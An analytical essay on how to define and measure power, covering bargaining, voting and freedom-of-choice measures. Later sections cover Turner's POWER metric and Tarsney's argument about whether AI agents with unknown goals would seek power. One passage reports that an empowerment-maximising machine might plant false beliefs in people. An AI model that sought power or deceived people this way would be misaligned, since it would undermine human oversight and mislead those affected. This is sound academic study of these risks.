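- The strength of A's power is what it would cost B not to comply.

Dahl's teacher could get Jones to read a book by threatening to fail him. Suppose another teacher could do so just as reliably by promising to tutor Jones every evening for a month. Dahl's formula gives both teachers the same power. On Harsanyi's account, the first teacher gives up less to use this power, since making a threat takes a minute. The first teacher's power is also stronger if Jones would mind failing the course more than missing the tutoring.

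The strength of A's power therefore depends on what B wants. It is less clear whether the costs depend on A's preferences, because we can count the tutor's evenings without knowing his preferences, but we can't say how much he minds giving them up without knowing what else he wants to do. For cases where each side can put pressure on the other, Harsanyi used a different, game-theoretic measure of strength.

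### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson made B's wants part of the definition of A's power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom, because power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and he held that this equals B's dependence on A:

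P_ab = D_ba

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A controls, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, a builder depends on a lender more if he badly wants to build a house, and less if other lenders would also lend to him. Emerson left the exact formula to empirical research.

Power in this sense is a potential, as it is for Braham and Holler. It shows only if A demands something that B doesn't want to do. A's power over B doesn't depend on what A wants, so it satisfies Braham and Holler's core theorem. But A's wants determine B's power over A, so they affect A's power advantage, which Emerson defined as P_ab − P_ba. To calculate this difference, we need a common scale for the two people's dependence.

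Emerson described four ways for the weaker party, B, to become less dependent on the stronger party, A, or for A to become more dependent on B. He illustrated them with children who want playmates. A and B have only each other until a third child, C, moves in and makes friends with A. This makes A less dependent on B, and Emerson predicted that A would gradually come to dominate.

| Change that restores the balance | Among the children | What has changed |
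|---|---|---|
| B wants less of what A controls | B loses interest in playing together | B's wants |
| B finds another source | B makes friends with C or someone new | B's options |
| A wants more of what B controls | A comes to value B's admiration | A's wants |
| A loses other sources | B and C deal with A only as a pair | A's options |

Half of these changes leave everyone's options unchanged. If Emerson is right that they alter the balance of power, options alone can't determine that balance.

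But not every change in B's wants has this effect. B may come to mind A's demands less, for example by deciding they are reasonable. Emerson called this cost reduction. It makes the relationship less painful for B, but B still depends on A for the same things, and A can still make new demands.

Emerson's example of weaker parties joining forces is organised labour. The result depends heavily on how many join. De Luca modelled four peasants who sell their work to one landowner. When two of them formed a union and worked less, wages rose, but the two members ended up worse off while the other two gained. When all four joined, wages reached their maximum.

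### A measure from five axioms

The economists Joseph-Simon Görlach and Nicolas Motz wanted a number for bargaining power in any game where the players' interests conflict. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, start with a military alliance of a hawkish, a dovish and a moderate country. If the alliance adopts the moderate country's favourite policy, this could be because the moderate country dominates or because the other two have compromised. To find out, we can ask what the alliance would have done if the moderate country had been hawkish or dovish. Napel and Widgrén also measured power by how sensitive outcomes are to preferences, but Görlach and Motz derive their formula from five axioms:

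- A player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
- A player has a power of 1 if, given what the others actually want, the outcome is always the one that would result if everyone shared her preferences, whatever those were. They call her a local dictator.
- If a public lottery decides which of several games the players will play, a player's power is her average power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. This applies only if agreement among all the players would be worth the same to her in each game.
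- If a small change in a player's preferences in one game has the same effect as a larger change in another, her power is proportionally greater in the first.
- Adding further hypothetical preferences to the analysis doesn't change anyone's power.

Görlach and Motz prove that only one formula satisfies all five. It replaces the player's utility function with that of each other player in turn. If *u* stands for everyone's actual utility functions and u′ for the replacement, each swap gives the ratio

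[v(u) − v(u, but she has u′)] / [v(everyone has hers) − v(everyone has u′)]

where *v* is how good the resulting outcome is by her actual utility function. The numerator is what she would lose by pursuing the other player's wants instead of her own. The denominator is what she would lose if everybody switched from pursuing her wants to pursuing the other player's. Her power is the average of these ratios, leaving out players whose wants are the same as hers.

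In Rubinstein's game with an impatient Ben, Nora gets 0.71. If she had Ben's wants, she would let him have everything and lose the whole 0.71. She would lose 1 if everybody switched from wanting her to have it all to wanting Ben to have it all. Her power is therefore 0.71 and Ben's is 0.29, the same as their shares. More generally, Görlach and Motz prove that a player's power equals her share if each player's utility is her share of a fixed total and none of the total is wasted, either in the actual game or after the swaps.

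The formula can also give a negative number. In one example, three players with ideal points of 0, 0.5 and 1 choose a point between 0 and 1. The first makes an offer to the second, who can refuse it and bargain with the third instead. That bargaining would end at 0.75, so the second player accepts any point within 0.25 of 0.5, and the first offers 0.25. If the third player had been willing to settle for 0.5, the first would have had to offer 0.5, which the third would have liked better than 0.25. Görlach and Motz calculate a power of 0.5 for each of the first two players and −0.25 for the third. It's hard to see what a negative ability would be, so the formula seems to measure whether what a player wants helps her, rather than what she is able to do.

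They also use an example in which a player gets a lot but has no power. With probability 0.9, the first player gets a whole cake. Otherwise, the second player proposes a division, and if the first refuses it, neither gets anything. In that case, the second player proposes to keep everything and the first accepts. The first player gets 0.9 of the cake on average, but his power is 0 because he would get just as much even if he wanted the second player to have it all.

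This separates power from luck, but it ignores the first player's ability to refuse an offer. If he would rather see the cake thrown away than accept nothing, the second player will have to offer him some. The formula leaves out this possibility because it uses only preferences that some player in the game already has. In an example from the same paper, a couple divide their time between paid work and the home. If the wife's wage is low enough, she stays at home full-time, which is also what her husband wants, so the formula gives her 0 and him 1, even though she could have gone out to work.

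Görlach and Motz accept that someone designing an institution may want to know how much power the rules give each player, whatever the players want. They calculate this by averaging over a distribution of possible preferences, and show that suitable distributions reproduce the Penrose and Shapley–Shubik figures for voting.

When preferences are known, players with the same formal rights can have very different power. In *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, Görlach and Motz (2023) used an earlier version of the measure to study European Union laws from 2009 to 2019. The Parliament, the Commission and the Council each had a veto. The Parliament had the most influence individually, because the Commission and the Council usually agreed, which made each one's veto redundant. But together those two had far more influence than the Parliament, because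 they were happier with the existing laws and so had less to lose if no agreement was reached.

### A newer proposal

In *Mapping Power Relations*, De Luca (2025) measures power by changing a player's wants, as Görlach and Motz do, but without borrowing the new wants from other players. He describes each player's attitude by the weights that player puts on everyone's payoffs, so a player may be selfish, help another player or try to harm one. A's power over B is the difference between B's payoff when A cares only about helping B and when A cares only about harming B. De Luca divides this by the change in B's payoff if everyone, including B, switched from helping B to harming B.

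De Luca criticises Görlach and Motz for letting the researcher decide which utility functions are relevant. This seems a minor problem, since their last axiom ensures that the choice doesn't affect the result. His measure does have the advantage of including hostile players, whom Görlach and Motz consider only if one is already in the game.

But De Luca's measure of one player's power over another doesn't capture differences in need. In a game where Nora and Ben must agree before either gets anything, she could give him everything or leave him with nothing, and he could do the same to her. Each therefore has a power of 1 over the other, however cautious or hungry they are. Although the measure uses payoffs, this result is close to what Braham and Holler would say.

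### Someone who can refuse only by starving

Braham and Holler could answer that caution, impatience and need cause an unequal result but are not parts of power. Ben can wait as long as Nora can. He just dislikes waiting more, as Robinson Crusoe dislikes Wagner. A shy person may also get less, but we wouldn't say the rules gave him less power. This answer seems right if Ben accepts a poor offer because he wants to finish before lunch.

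Suppose Ben has no food or money, and Nora owns the only farm within reach. She offers him a tenth of the harvest if he will work for her. Neither can force the other to agree, so on the preference-free account each has a veto and neither has more power than the other. That conclusion is less convincing if Ben accepts because he would otherwise die.

A defender of that account can point out that if Ben and Nora don't agree, he starves and she has an unharvested field. If he had a sack of flour, the game form would be different, because he could refuse and still eat. Much of his weakness therefore comes from his lack of alternatives, not from any unusual wants. This is a good reply, and it matches the part of Emerson's theory that concerns availability. But a game form only lists the outcomes. To conclude that Ben is weaker, we also have to know that starving is worse for him than losing a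 harvest is for Nora.

We could also treat refusal as Braham and Holler treat an action ruled out by a phobia, and remove it from Ben's list of strategies. Nora could then impose any terms she liked, which seems closer to the truth. But we would be removing it because of how much he wants to live. A hunger striker in the same position could refuse, so we would have to know Ben's wants before we could write down the game form. We would also have to either remove refusal or keep it, which can't reflect degrees of need, such as whether Ben would lose his life, his home or only a holiday by refusing.

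Preference-based measures don't all give the expected answer either. Suppose Nora and Ben divide the harvest as Nash proposed, and Ben's utility is his share raised to the power *a*. A smaller *a* means the first mouthful matters more to him compared with the rest. His share is then *a*/(1 + *a*), and we can apply Görlach and Motz's formula to the result.

| *a* | Ben's share of the harvest | Ben's power by Görlach and Motz's formula |
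|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| 1/9 | 1/10 | 0.77 |

As Ben becomes more desperate, his share of the harvest falls, but his power by the formula rises. This is because the formula measures his gain in his own utility, and a tenth of the harvest gives him 77% of the utility that all of it would. Emerson's and Harsanyi's accounts fit the case better. Ben badly wants food and can't get it anywhere else, so Nora has a great deal of power over him, and the strength of that power is how much worse off he would be if he starved.

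Nora can make sure that Ben either works for her or starves, whatever he wants. But she can get him to work for a tenth of the harvest only if he would rather do that than starve, and she couldn't get the hunger striker to do it. Her ability to get Ben to work on these terms is an ability to affect an outcome, which is what Braham and Holler mean by power, and it depends on what Ben wants. The core theorem is consistent with this, because it excludes only Nora's own wants from a measure of her power. But the dependence on Ben's wants counts against their further claim that power lies only in the game form.

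It is less clear whether Ben's hunger also reduces his own power. Suppose Nora would give up half the harvest rather than lose it all. If she believed that Ben had hidden food, he could demand half and get it, although he would be just as hungry. So it is her knowledge of his hunger, rather than the hunger itself, that weakens his demand. But if she refused anyway, he would have to give in or die.

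## The view that power is success averaged over possible wants

If Ben's hunger reduces his power, he becomes more powerful after a good meal, even though the rules still give him the same choices. One way to avoid this result is to ask what an agent would get under each of the wants it might have. Wants then help to define power, but the agent's actual wants don't affect how much power it has. This view varies the actor's own preferences, whereas Dowding held those fixed and varied everyone else's.

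### Getting one's way whatever one wants

The philosopher Alvin Goldman complained in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) that theorists had no framework precise enough to investigate questions such as how far a power elite dominates a country. For Goldman, someone has power over an issue if it would go whichever way that person wanted. If the issue is whether a proposal passes, this means two things:

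- If she wanted it to pass, it would pass.
- If she wanted it to fail, it would fail.

Someone meets the first condition if she wants the proposal to pass and it does. The second condition is about what would happen if she wanted it to fail, and it distinguishes power from luck. When Nora, Ben and Cara all want a new library, Nora gets it. But if she had wanted the plan to fail, the other two would have outvoted her, so she had no power over it. Vera meets both conditions on every issue, because she can always sign her form.

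If Ben and Cara disagree about the library, Nora does have power over it. So by this test her power depends on what her colleagues want, and it can vary from issue to issue even though the rules stay the same.

In these cases, the test gives the same result as decisiveness. The results differ when someone can't turn a want into the right action. Suppose Nora faces a safe and doesn't know the code. Some sequence of key presses would open it, but if she wanted it open, it would almost certainly stay shut. Braham and Holler could reach the same verdict as the test by treating what she knows as part of the game form.

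Goldman's test and decisiveness also give different results when someone gets her way without acting. Imagine a film star whose assistants work out what she would like before she asks. She would get her way whatever she wanted, so she has power by Goldman's test, which seems right. By Barry's formula, her success is luck, because she doesn't have to try. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine it, and it is less clear whether the star has power in this sense.

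Braham's example of a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's is the reverse case. A list of what the slave wanted and what happened would show a match every time, just as the star's would. But the star's list matches because the assistants follow the star's wants, while the slave's matches because his wants follow his master's. To see the difference, we have to imagine the slave's wants changing while his master's stay the same, in which case he wouldn't get what he wanted.

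### POWER

Goldman's two conditions give only a yes or a no. To get a number, we can average how well the agent would do over all the wants it might have. The computer scientist Alexander Turner and his co-authors did this for artificial agents. They wanted to know whether machines with arbitrary goals would tend to seek power, so their measure couldn't assume any particular goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, brings this work together. The measure is called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word:

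POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the agent's present state. The other parts are as follows:

- R is a reward function, which assigns each state a number for how much the agent would like to be in it. It represents one goal the agent might have.
- γ is the agent's discount factor for each step of delay, as in Rubinstein's bargaining game.
- V\*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect, starting from *s*, if it pursued R perfectly.
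- The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and gets that reward whatever it does next.
- E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which sets how likely the agent is to have each goal.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ adjusts the scale. A reward of 1 on every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by this factor turns the total back into 1.

Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of *n* end states and then stays there for good. It will choose the one with the highest reward, M, and receive M on every future step. After rescaling, this is worth exactly M, so its POWER is the average value of M. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that all *n* of them are below some number *x* is *x*ⁿ, which makes the average of the highest one

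n/(n + 1)

The result is different if each end state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The highest reward is then 1 unless every reward is 0, so POWER is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| End states the agent can choose from | POWER if all rewards from 0 to 1 are equally likely | POWER if each reward is 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.271 |

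More options give more POWER in both columns, but the proportional increase is larger in the second. In the first column, an agent with three options has 1.5 times the POWER of an agent with one option. In the second, it has 2.7 times as much. The second column describes agents who are hard to please and will probably be disappointed by any one place, so a third option adds nearly as much POWER as a second. In the first column, a third option adds half as much as a second.

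The first row is odd because an agent with only one option still has some POWER. It does because wherever it ends up will suit some of its possible goals. Goldman's test excludes this kind of success as luck. We can remove the luck by subtracting what a bystander would get and rescaling, as the strategic power index does.

The average also leaves one of the agent's preferences, its patience, fixed. Suppose the agent must spend one step in a corridor before choosing among three end states, and the corridor has a random reward of its own. With rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent's POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is 0.725 if it is patient (γ = 0.9) and 0.625 if it is impatient (γ = 0.5). An agent that can choose between two end states immediately has a POWER of 0.667 whatever its γ. So three options after a delay give the patient agent more POWER than two options now, but give the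 impatient agent less. Someone who thinks that power shouldn't depend on what an agent wants would have to explain why patience is an exception.

### Several agents

POWER as defined above treats the rest of the world as machinery. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends it to other people, using the example of a team project. How well you can do depends on whether your teammates carry out your orders, sabotage you or pursue their own aims, so we have to specify what they do. Stavrianos gives each player a "type", which determines what that player wants, and a strategy, which determines how each type acts. A player's POWER is then

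POWER_i = E[max_a u_i(t, a, σ_−i)]

Here *t* is player *i*'s type, *a* is an action open to her, σ_−i is the other players' strategies, and u_i is her expected reward. For each type she might be, we find the expected reward from her best action with the other players' strategies held fixed. We then average these rewards over her types.

His main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number *c*, so one player's gain is another's loss. In these games,

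the sum of all the players' POWER ≥ c

The two sides are equal only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. The proof is that POWER measures what each player could get with her best action, which is at least as much as she actually gets, and the players' actual payoffs add up to *c*.

Suppose Nora and Ben each put down a penny. A coin toss beforehand determines which of them wants the pennies to match and which wants them to differ, and both know the result. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so *c* is 1.

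| How they play | Nora's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben always shows heads, Nora chooses at random | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, either player could win every time by exploiting the other's habit. They couldn't both do so at once, which is why the total exceeds 1. When Nora starts choosing at random, Ben can no longer exploit her and loses half his POWER. Hers stays the same, because it depends on how Ben plays. Stavrianos concludes that as players with opposed goals get better at the game, power becomes scarce, and one player can gain it only at another's expense. Turner, who supervised the work, had expected the total to be constant regardless of how people played.

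Turner first considered assuming that everyone else would do all they could to frustrate the player's goal, whatever it was. That would have measured what she can guarantee, much as Miller does, without requiring any information about the others. With the others' strategies fixed, we need to know how they will play, which usually means knowing what they want.

Fixing other agents' strategies also leaves out any power that works by changing them. Turner acknowledges this in the discussion of the post, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If you are convinced that the other driver will tear off his steering wheel, you swerve, and his POWER doesn't include what he gains from that. Similarly, the mayor's veto leads the council to cut its budget from 0.8 to 0.6. If we hold the budget at 0.6, we count her ability to reject it but not her influence on its size.

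The definition also counts Braham's slave as powerful. It allows players' types to be correlated, and what a player expects from the others depends on her own type. If the slave always wants what his master wants, then whatever the slave's type, his master shares it and brings about what they both want. The slave's POWER is therefore 1, the same as his master's, even if he has no actions to choose from. We can avoid this by drawing the slave's type independently of his master's, as Goldman's test in effect does. With two equally likely wants, his POWER then falls to 1/2, the same as a spectator's.

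### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a related measure for machines that are supposed to increase people's power. It roughly counts how many goals a person could reach, giving less weight to goals she would reach only some of the time:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over a list of possible goals *g*, and V(g) is the probability that the person would attain *g* if it were her goal. The exponent ζ (zeta), which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, is greater than 1 so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, which equals her empowerment if those are the only possible outcomes.

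Heitzig and Potham assume that a goal is an event that either happens or doesn't. This puts everybody's V on a scale from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem Karlsson's measure had with arbitrary units of utility. The machine doesn't know or guess which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how she would act if she had each one. People in this model act partly from habit and partly by planning, and make mistakes when they plan. They also expect the machine to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption to give the machine a reason to make promises, and don't claim that it is realistic.

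If we apply the formula to the committee, with "passes" and "fails" as the only goals and no mistakes, we get the following:

| | Chance of a pass if she wants one | Chance of a failure if she wants one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nora, colleagues toss coins | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.17 |
| Nora, colleagues always vote yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectator, everyone always votes yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
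| Spectator, everyone tosses coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

The two spectators' scores differ by one bit, although neither has any say. If the members stopped tossing coins and passed everything, the spectator's power would therefore rise from −1 to 0. The exponent makes the score increase with certainty as well as control. With an exponent of 1, both spectators would score 0.

Allowing for mistakes also means that a person is less likely to pick the right option when there are more of them. Suppose each of *k* buttons achieves a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β (beta) means fewer mistakes. If β is 2, she picks the right button 88% of the time when there are two buttons, 60% when there are six and 13% when there are fifty.

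| Number of buttons | Power in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.09 |
| 50 | −0.22 |

So a machine that maximised this measure would offer her six buttons rather than fifty, while one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. Braham and Holler might say that she can press any of the fifty. But if she can't find the button she wants, she is in much the same position as Nora at the safe.

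Heitzig and Potham tested the measure once, in a small simulation. A simulated person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that she couldn't open. The robot didn't know about the green square and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. This shows that a machine can learn to help in this way without guessing the person's goal. It isn't much evidence for this measure over others, because opening the door would also increase the person's empowerment. The simulation also had only one person, so it didn't test how the robot would share power among people.

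Heitzig and Potham analysed other cases without simulating them and found that the machine might give people false beliefs about each other if true beliefs would make them worse at reaching their goals. This counts as empowerment under the formula, though many people would hesitate to call it that.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, later derived the formula from axioms. Under one axiom, adding a goal the person can't reach doesn't change her power. Under another, if two parts of her life don't affect each other, her power over both together is the sum of her power over each. They prove that only the logarithm of a sum like the one above, with an exponent greater than 1, satisfies all the axioms. Another axiom requires every goal on the list to count equally, which is an assumption about what people might want.

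### Whether the distribution brings preferences back in

Someone who wanted to define power without preferences could object that these measures make matters worse. They replace one agent's wants, which we could at least ask about, with a population of wants that the theorist has made up, and the results depend on which population the theorist chooses. For example, assuming that each end state has a 1 in 10 chance of being satisfactory amounts to assuming that agents are hard to please, which makes a third option more valuable.

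The list of goals matters as much as the weights. Suppose Cara can decide whether the town gets a library or a pool. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, she has one bit of power. If she can also choose a red or blue door for the library, and the list counts the library with each door as a separate goal, she has 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such lists can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest counting each possible state of the world as one goal. But someone still has to decide how finely to describe the world, and Garrett and Tsebelis made the same complaint about treating all states of the world as equally likely.

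The usual reply is that the distribution expresses our ignorance about the agent and doesn't claim that anyone has these wants. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most careful version. He grants that in one natural sense, power is the ability to bring about what one desires. But if we want to predict what an agent will do when we don't know its goals, our notion of power can't depend on them. He represents ignorance by a random utility function and thinks that ignorance justifies only three assumptions:

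- The distribution treats all outcomes alike. If we swap the utilities of two outcomes, the result is exactly as likely as before.
- It doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- The agent almost certainly cares which outcome it gets, since otherwise it would have no goals.

Tarsney doesn't assume that all utilities are equally likely or that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. This improves on picking a distribution for convenience. For instance, it excludes the distribution in the second column of the POWER table, which allows only rewards of 0 and 1 and, with three end states, leaves the agent indifferent among all three 73% of the time.

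But the three assumptions don't determine how much power an agent has. Suppose we draw each reward by taking a random number between 0 and 1 and raising it to the ninth power. This satisfies all three assumptions, and POWER comes to 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25 for one, two and three options. Evenly spread rewards also satisfy them, but give 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we have no reason to prefer either set of figures. This is less of a problem for Tarsney than for Turner, because Tarsney looks for comparisons that hold under every distribution he allows. Some comparisons don't, since changing the distribution can reverse which of two positions has more power.

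A distribution can be useful even if it doesn't resemble what anyone wants. Turner tested a method for preventing irreversible damage when designers have specified a machine's main task badly. It penalises the machine for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals while it works. In small grid worlds, the method worked even when he generated the other goals at random, so they contained no information about what the designers really wanted. A robot that breaks expensive equipment becomes less able to do many things, probably including the designers' true goal.

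The appeal to ignorance raises another difficulty, because people may differ in what they know. Under unanimity, with two colleagues who vote by tossing coins, Nora gets her way with probability 1/4 if she wants a proposal to pass and 1 if she wants it to fail. Someone who knows nothing about her would average the two and get 5/8. Her sister, who knows that she wants it to fail, would get 1. It would be strange if Nora's power depended on who was assessing it.

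Heitzig and Potham propose something similar for their machine, which could start out ignorant of people's goals and then give more weight to the goals people turn out to have. They describe this as a range between a purely empowering machine and a pure assistant. At the assistant end, the sum contains only the person's actual goal, so it measures how likely she is to succeed in getting what she wants, and that success may include a good deal of luck.

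To avoid this, we can ignore what we know about the agent, as Felsenthal and Machover do when they assess a constitution. Nora then scores 5/8 whatever she wants and whoever calculates the score, so the measure satisfies Braham and Holler's core theorem. But the distribution is now a convention for comparing positions and no longer describes anyone's real uncertainty. Someone who gave more weight to the power to block proposals than to the power to pass them would get a different figure from the same rules.

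## Whether options can be ranked by power without any preferences

Miller's test of inclusion ranks some positions by power without weights. Suppose Cara can choose a library or a pool for the town, while Ben can choose a library, a pool or a park. Ben can do everything Cara can, so he has at least as much power, whatever either of them wants.

The test assumes that the person who has the menu also picks from it. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist Foster (2010) imagines a mortal enemy picking instead, in which case a longer menu can harm that person but cannot help them.

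Inclusion also leaves many pairs of menus unranked. If Ben can choose only a park or a museum, neither his menu nor Cara's contains the other. With four possible outcomes, inclusion ranks 50 of the 105 pairs of menus. With ten outcomes, it ranks only 11% of the pairs.

### Counting options

Economists usually treat this as a problem about freedom of choice. Braham explains that having the power to do something implies being free to do it, but a person can be free to do something, because nobody prevents her, and still be unable to do it. If someone always gets the option she picks, this difference disappears, and a ranking of menus by freedom is also a ranking by power.

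Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- Any two menus with a single option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank.

They proved that if the ranking is also transitive, it must rank menus by their number of options, so a menu with more options gives more freedom and menus with equally many options give equal freedom.

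Suppose Cara's menu is a library or a pool, and Ben's is a park or a museum. A library alone gives as much freedom as a park alone. Adding a pool to both keeps them equal, so a choice of library or pool gives as much freedom as a choice of park or pool. A pool alone also gives as much freedom as a museum alone, and adding a park to both shows that a choice of park or pool gives as much freedom as a choice of park or museum. Cara and Ben therefore have equal freedom, although their menus share no options.

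Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend this ranking, which they called a "naive principle". According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), they concluded that we have to reject or weaken some of the axioms.

Foster worked out which axiom matters most by relaxing the others. If having two options only has to give at least as much freedom as having one, the axioms allow counting and one other ranking, which treats all menus as equal. If we also stop assuming that removing a shared option preserves the ranking, they allow counting up to a limit, so that a third brand of soap might add freedom but a thirtieth would not. None of these rankings considers what the options are, because the axiom about single options treats all options alike.

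### Walking home and hopping home

The economist Amartya Sen objected to that axiom. He compared being allowed to go home only by walking with being allowed to go home only by hopping on one leg. He would much rather walk, and he thought it absurd to say he had as much effective freedom in the second case as in the first.

Van Hees replies that preferences matter to the value of freedom but aren't needed to define it. On this view, the hopper and the walker have equally little choice, but the walker's one option is worth more to him. Braham and Holler drew the same distinction for power, using Hobbes's commander.

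According to Braham, the philosopher Ian Carter thinks freedom has "non-specific value", meaning that we value it for more than the particular things it lets us do. For example, someone struggling against chains may have no plan for what to do without them. If so, we have a reason to care how much freedom people have, apart from what their particular options are worth. Braham suggests that power may have such value too, because when we design a voting rule, we care how it distributes voting power even without knowing what the members will vote on.

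The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden tried to give preferences a smaller role by proposing that an extra option adds to a person's freedom only if some reasonable person in her position would prefer it to everything else on the menu. This conflicts with the axiom about single options. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then adding walking to a menu of hopping increases freedom, but adding hopping to a menu of walking doesn't. Walking alone therefore gives as much freedom as having both options, and more than hopping alone. But under the axiom, walking alone and hopping alone give equal freedom.

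I think van Hees's reply works against Sen's example. Two people with one option each have equally little choice, even if we pity the one who has to hop. But the reply also has to cover longer menus, and for those we need to know what counts as one option.

### What counts as one option

Suppose Nora can travel by car or bicycle, and Ben by train or bus. Each has two options. If Nora has two cars that differ only in colour, and we list them separately, she has three options and counts as having more freedom than Ben. If the buses come in three colours and we list those too, Ben has four options and counts as having more freedom than Nora. The ranking changes each time, although neither has gained a choice they would care about. Heitzig and Potham faced the same problem with the library that had a red or blue door.

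Pattanaik and Xu gave a similar example. By their first axiom, a train gives as much freedom as a blue car. If we add a red car to both menus, it follows that a train and a red car give only as much freedom as a blue car and a red car.

Inclusion is safer because a finer description of the options can't reverse the ranking of two menus. It can make them incomparable, for instance if the only car on Nora's menu is red and the only one on Ben's is blue.

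One remedy is to rank a set of options higher when its options differ more. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested putting similar options into groups and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that this ignores degrees of difference, so a choice between a blue train and a red bus counts as offering as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine. Other economists measured how widely the options are spread. On their rankings, a country where people may express only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions has as much freedom of speech as one that also allows everything in between.

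Van Hees tried to keep the axiom about single options and adjust the axiom about adding an option to two menus. If the menus give equal freedom, the new option should add more freedom to the menu it differs from more. If one menu already gives more freedom, and the new option differs from that menu at least as much as from the other, that menu should still give more freedom after the option is added to both. He first measured an option's distance from a menu as its distance from the nearest option on that menu.

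These requirements contradict each other. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks:

1. A menu of only one week and a menu of only four weeks give equal freedom.
2. Add three weeks to both. It is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} gives more freedom than {3, 4}.
3. Add two weeks to both. It is one week away from the nearest option on each menu, so {1, 2, 3} gives more than {2, 3, 4}.
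4. Now add the same two options in the opposite order. By the same reasoning, {2, 3, 4} gives more than {1, 2, 3}.

Van Hees tried several other ways of measuring distance, but each led to an impossibility result. Even if one had worked, we would still need to decide how different two options are. We treat a red car and a blue car as nearly the same because hardly anyone minds which they drive. A measure of difference may therefore depend on what people generally care about, even if it doesn't depend on what the particular agent wants. Carter avoids the problem by denying that the diversity of someone's options affects how free she is, but then he can't use diversity to discount trivial variants.

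### All possible preferences at once

Foster describes another approach, on which one menu gives at least as much freedom as a second if its best option is at least as good on every preference the person might turn out to have. If we allow all possible preferences, this is the same as ranking menus by inclusion, because whenever Ben's menu contains something that Cara's doesn't, some possible preference puts it first, and on that preference his menu is better.

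To rank the remaining pairs, we have to weight the preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning them probabilities and averaging the value of the best available option. Foster notes that if all preference orderings are equally likely, this can amount to counting the options. Suppose there are four options and a person's favourite is worth 4 to her, the next 3, and so on. If every ordering is equally likely, the best option on her menu is worth 2.5 on average if she has one option, 3.33 with two, 3.75 with three and 4 with all four. Only the number of options matters, as it did for Turner's POWER.

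Counting options is more reasonable than it looks, at least once we have settled on a list of them, because it is what we get if we treat all of a person's possible tastes as equally likely. But real choices usually give only some chance of each outcome, which makes the options harder to count.

### Tarsney's four relations

Tarsney ranks positions by describing each one in terms of its lotteries, meaning all the combinations of probabilities that the agent could give to the possible outcomes. He wants to know whether agents with unknown goals, such as future AI systems, would tend to choose the more powerful of two positions. His "random agent" maximises expected utility and has a utility function drawn at random under his three assumptions.

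Tarsney then distinguishes three grades of convergent instrumental goal. A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution of goals he allows.

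He proves results about four such relations:

| Relation | Position X gives more power than position Y if | Strongest grade that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in Y lies strictly inside X's range, so that X allows a small change from it in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y if we swapped some outcomes for others in Y's lotteries | Weak |
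| Permuted interiority | After such a swap, every lottery in Y would lie strictly inside X's range | Strict |

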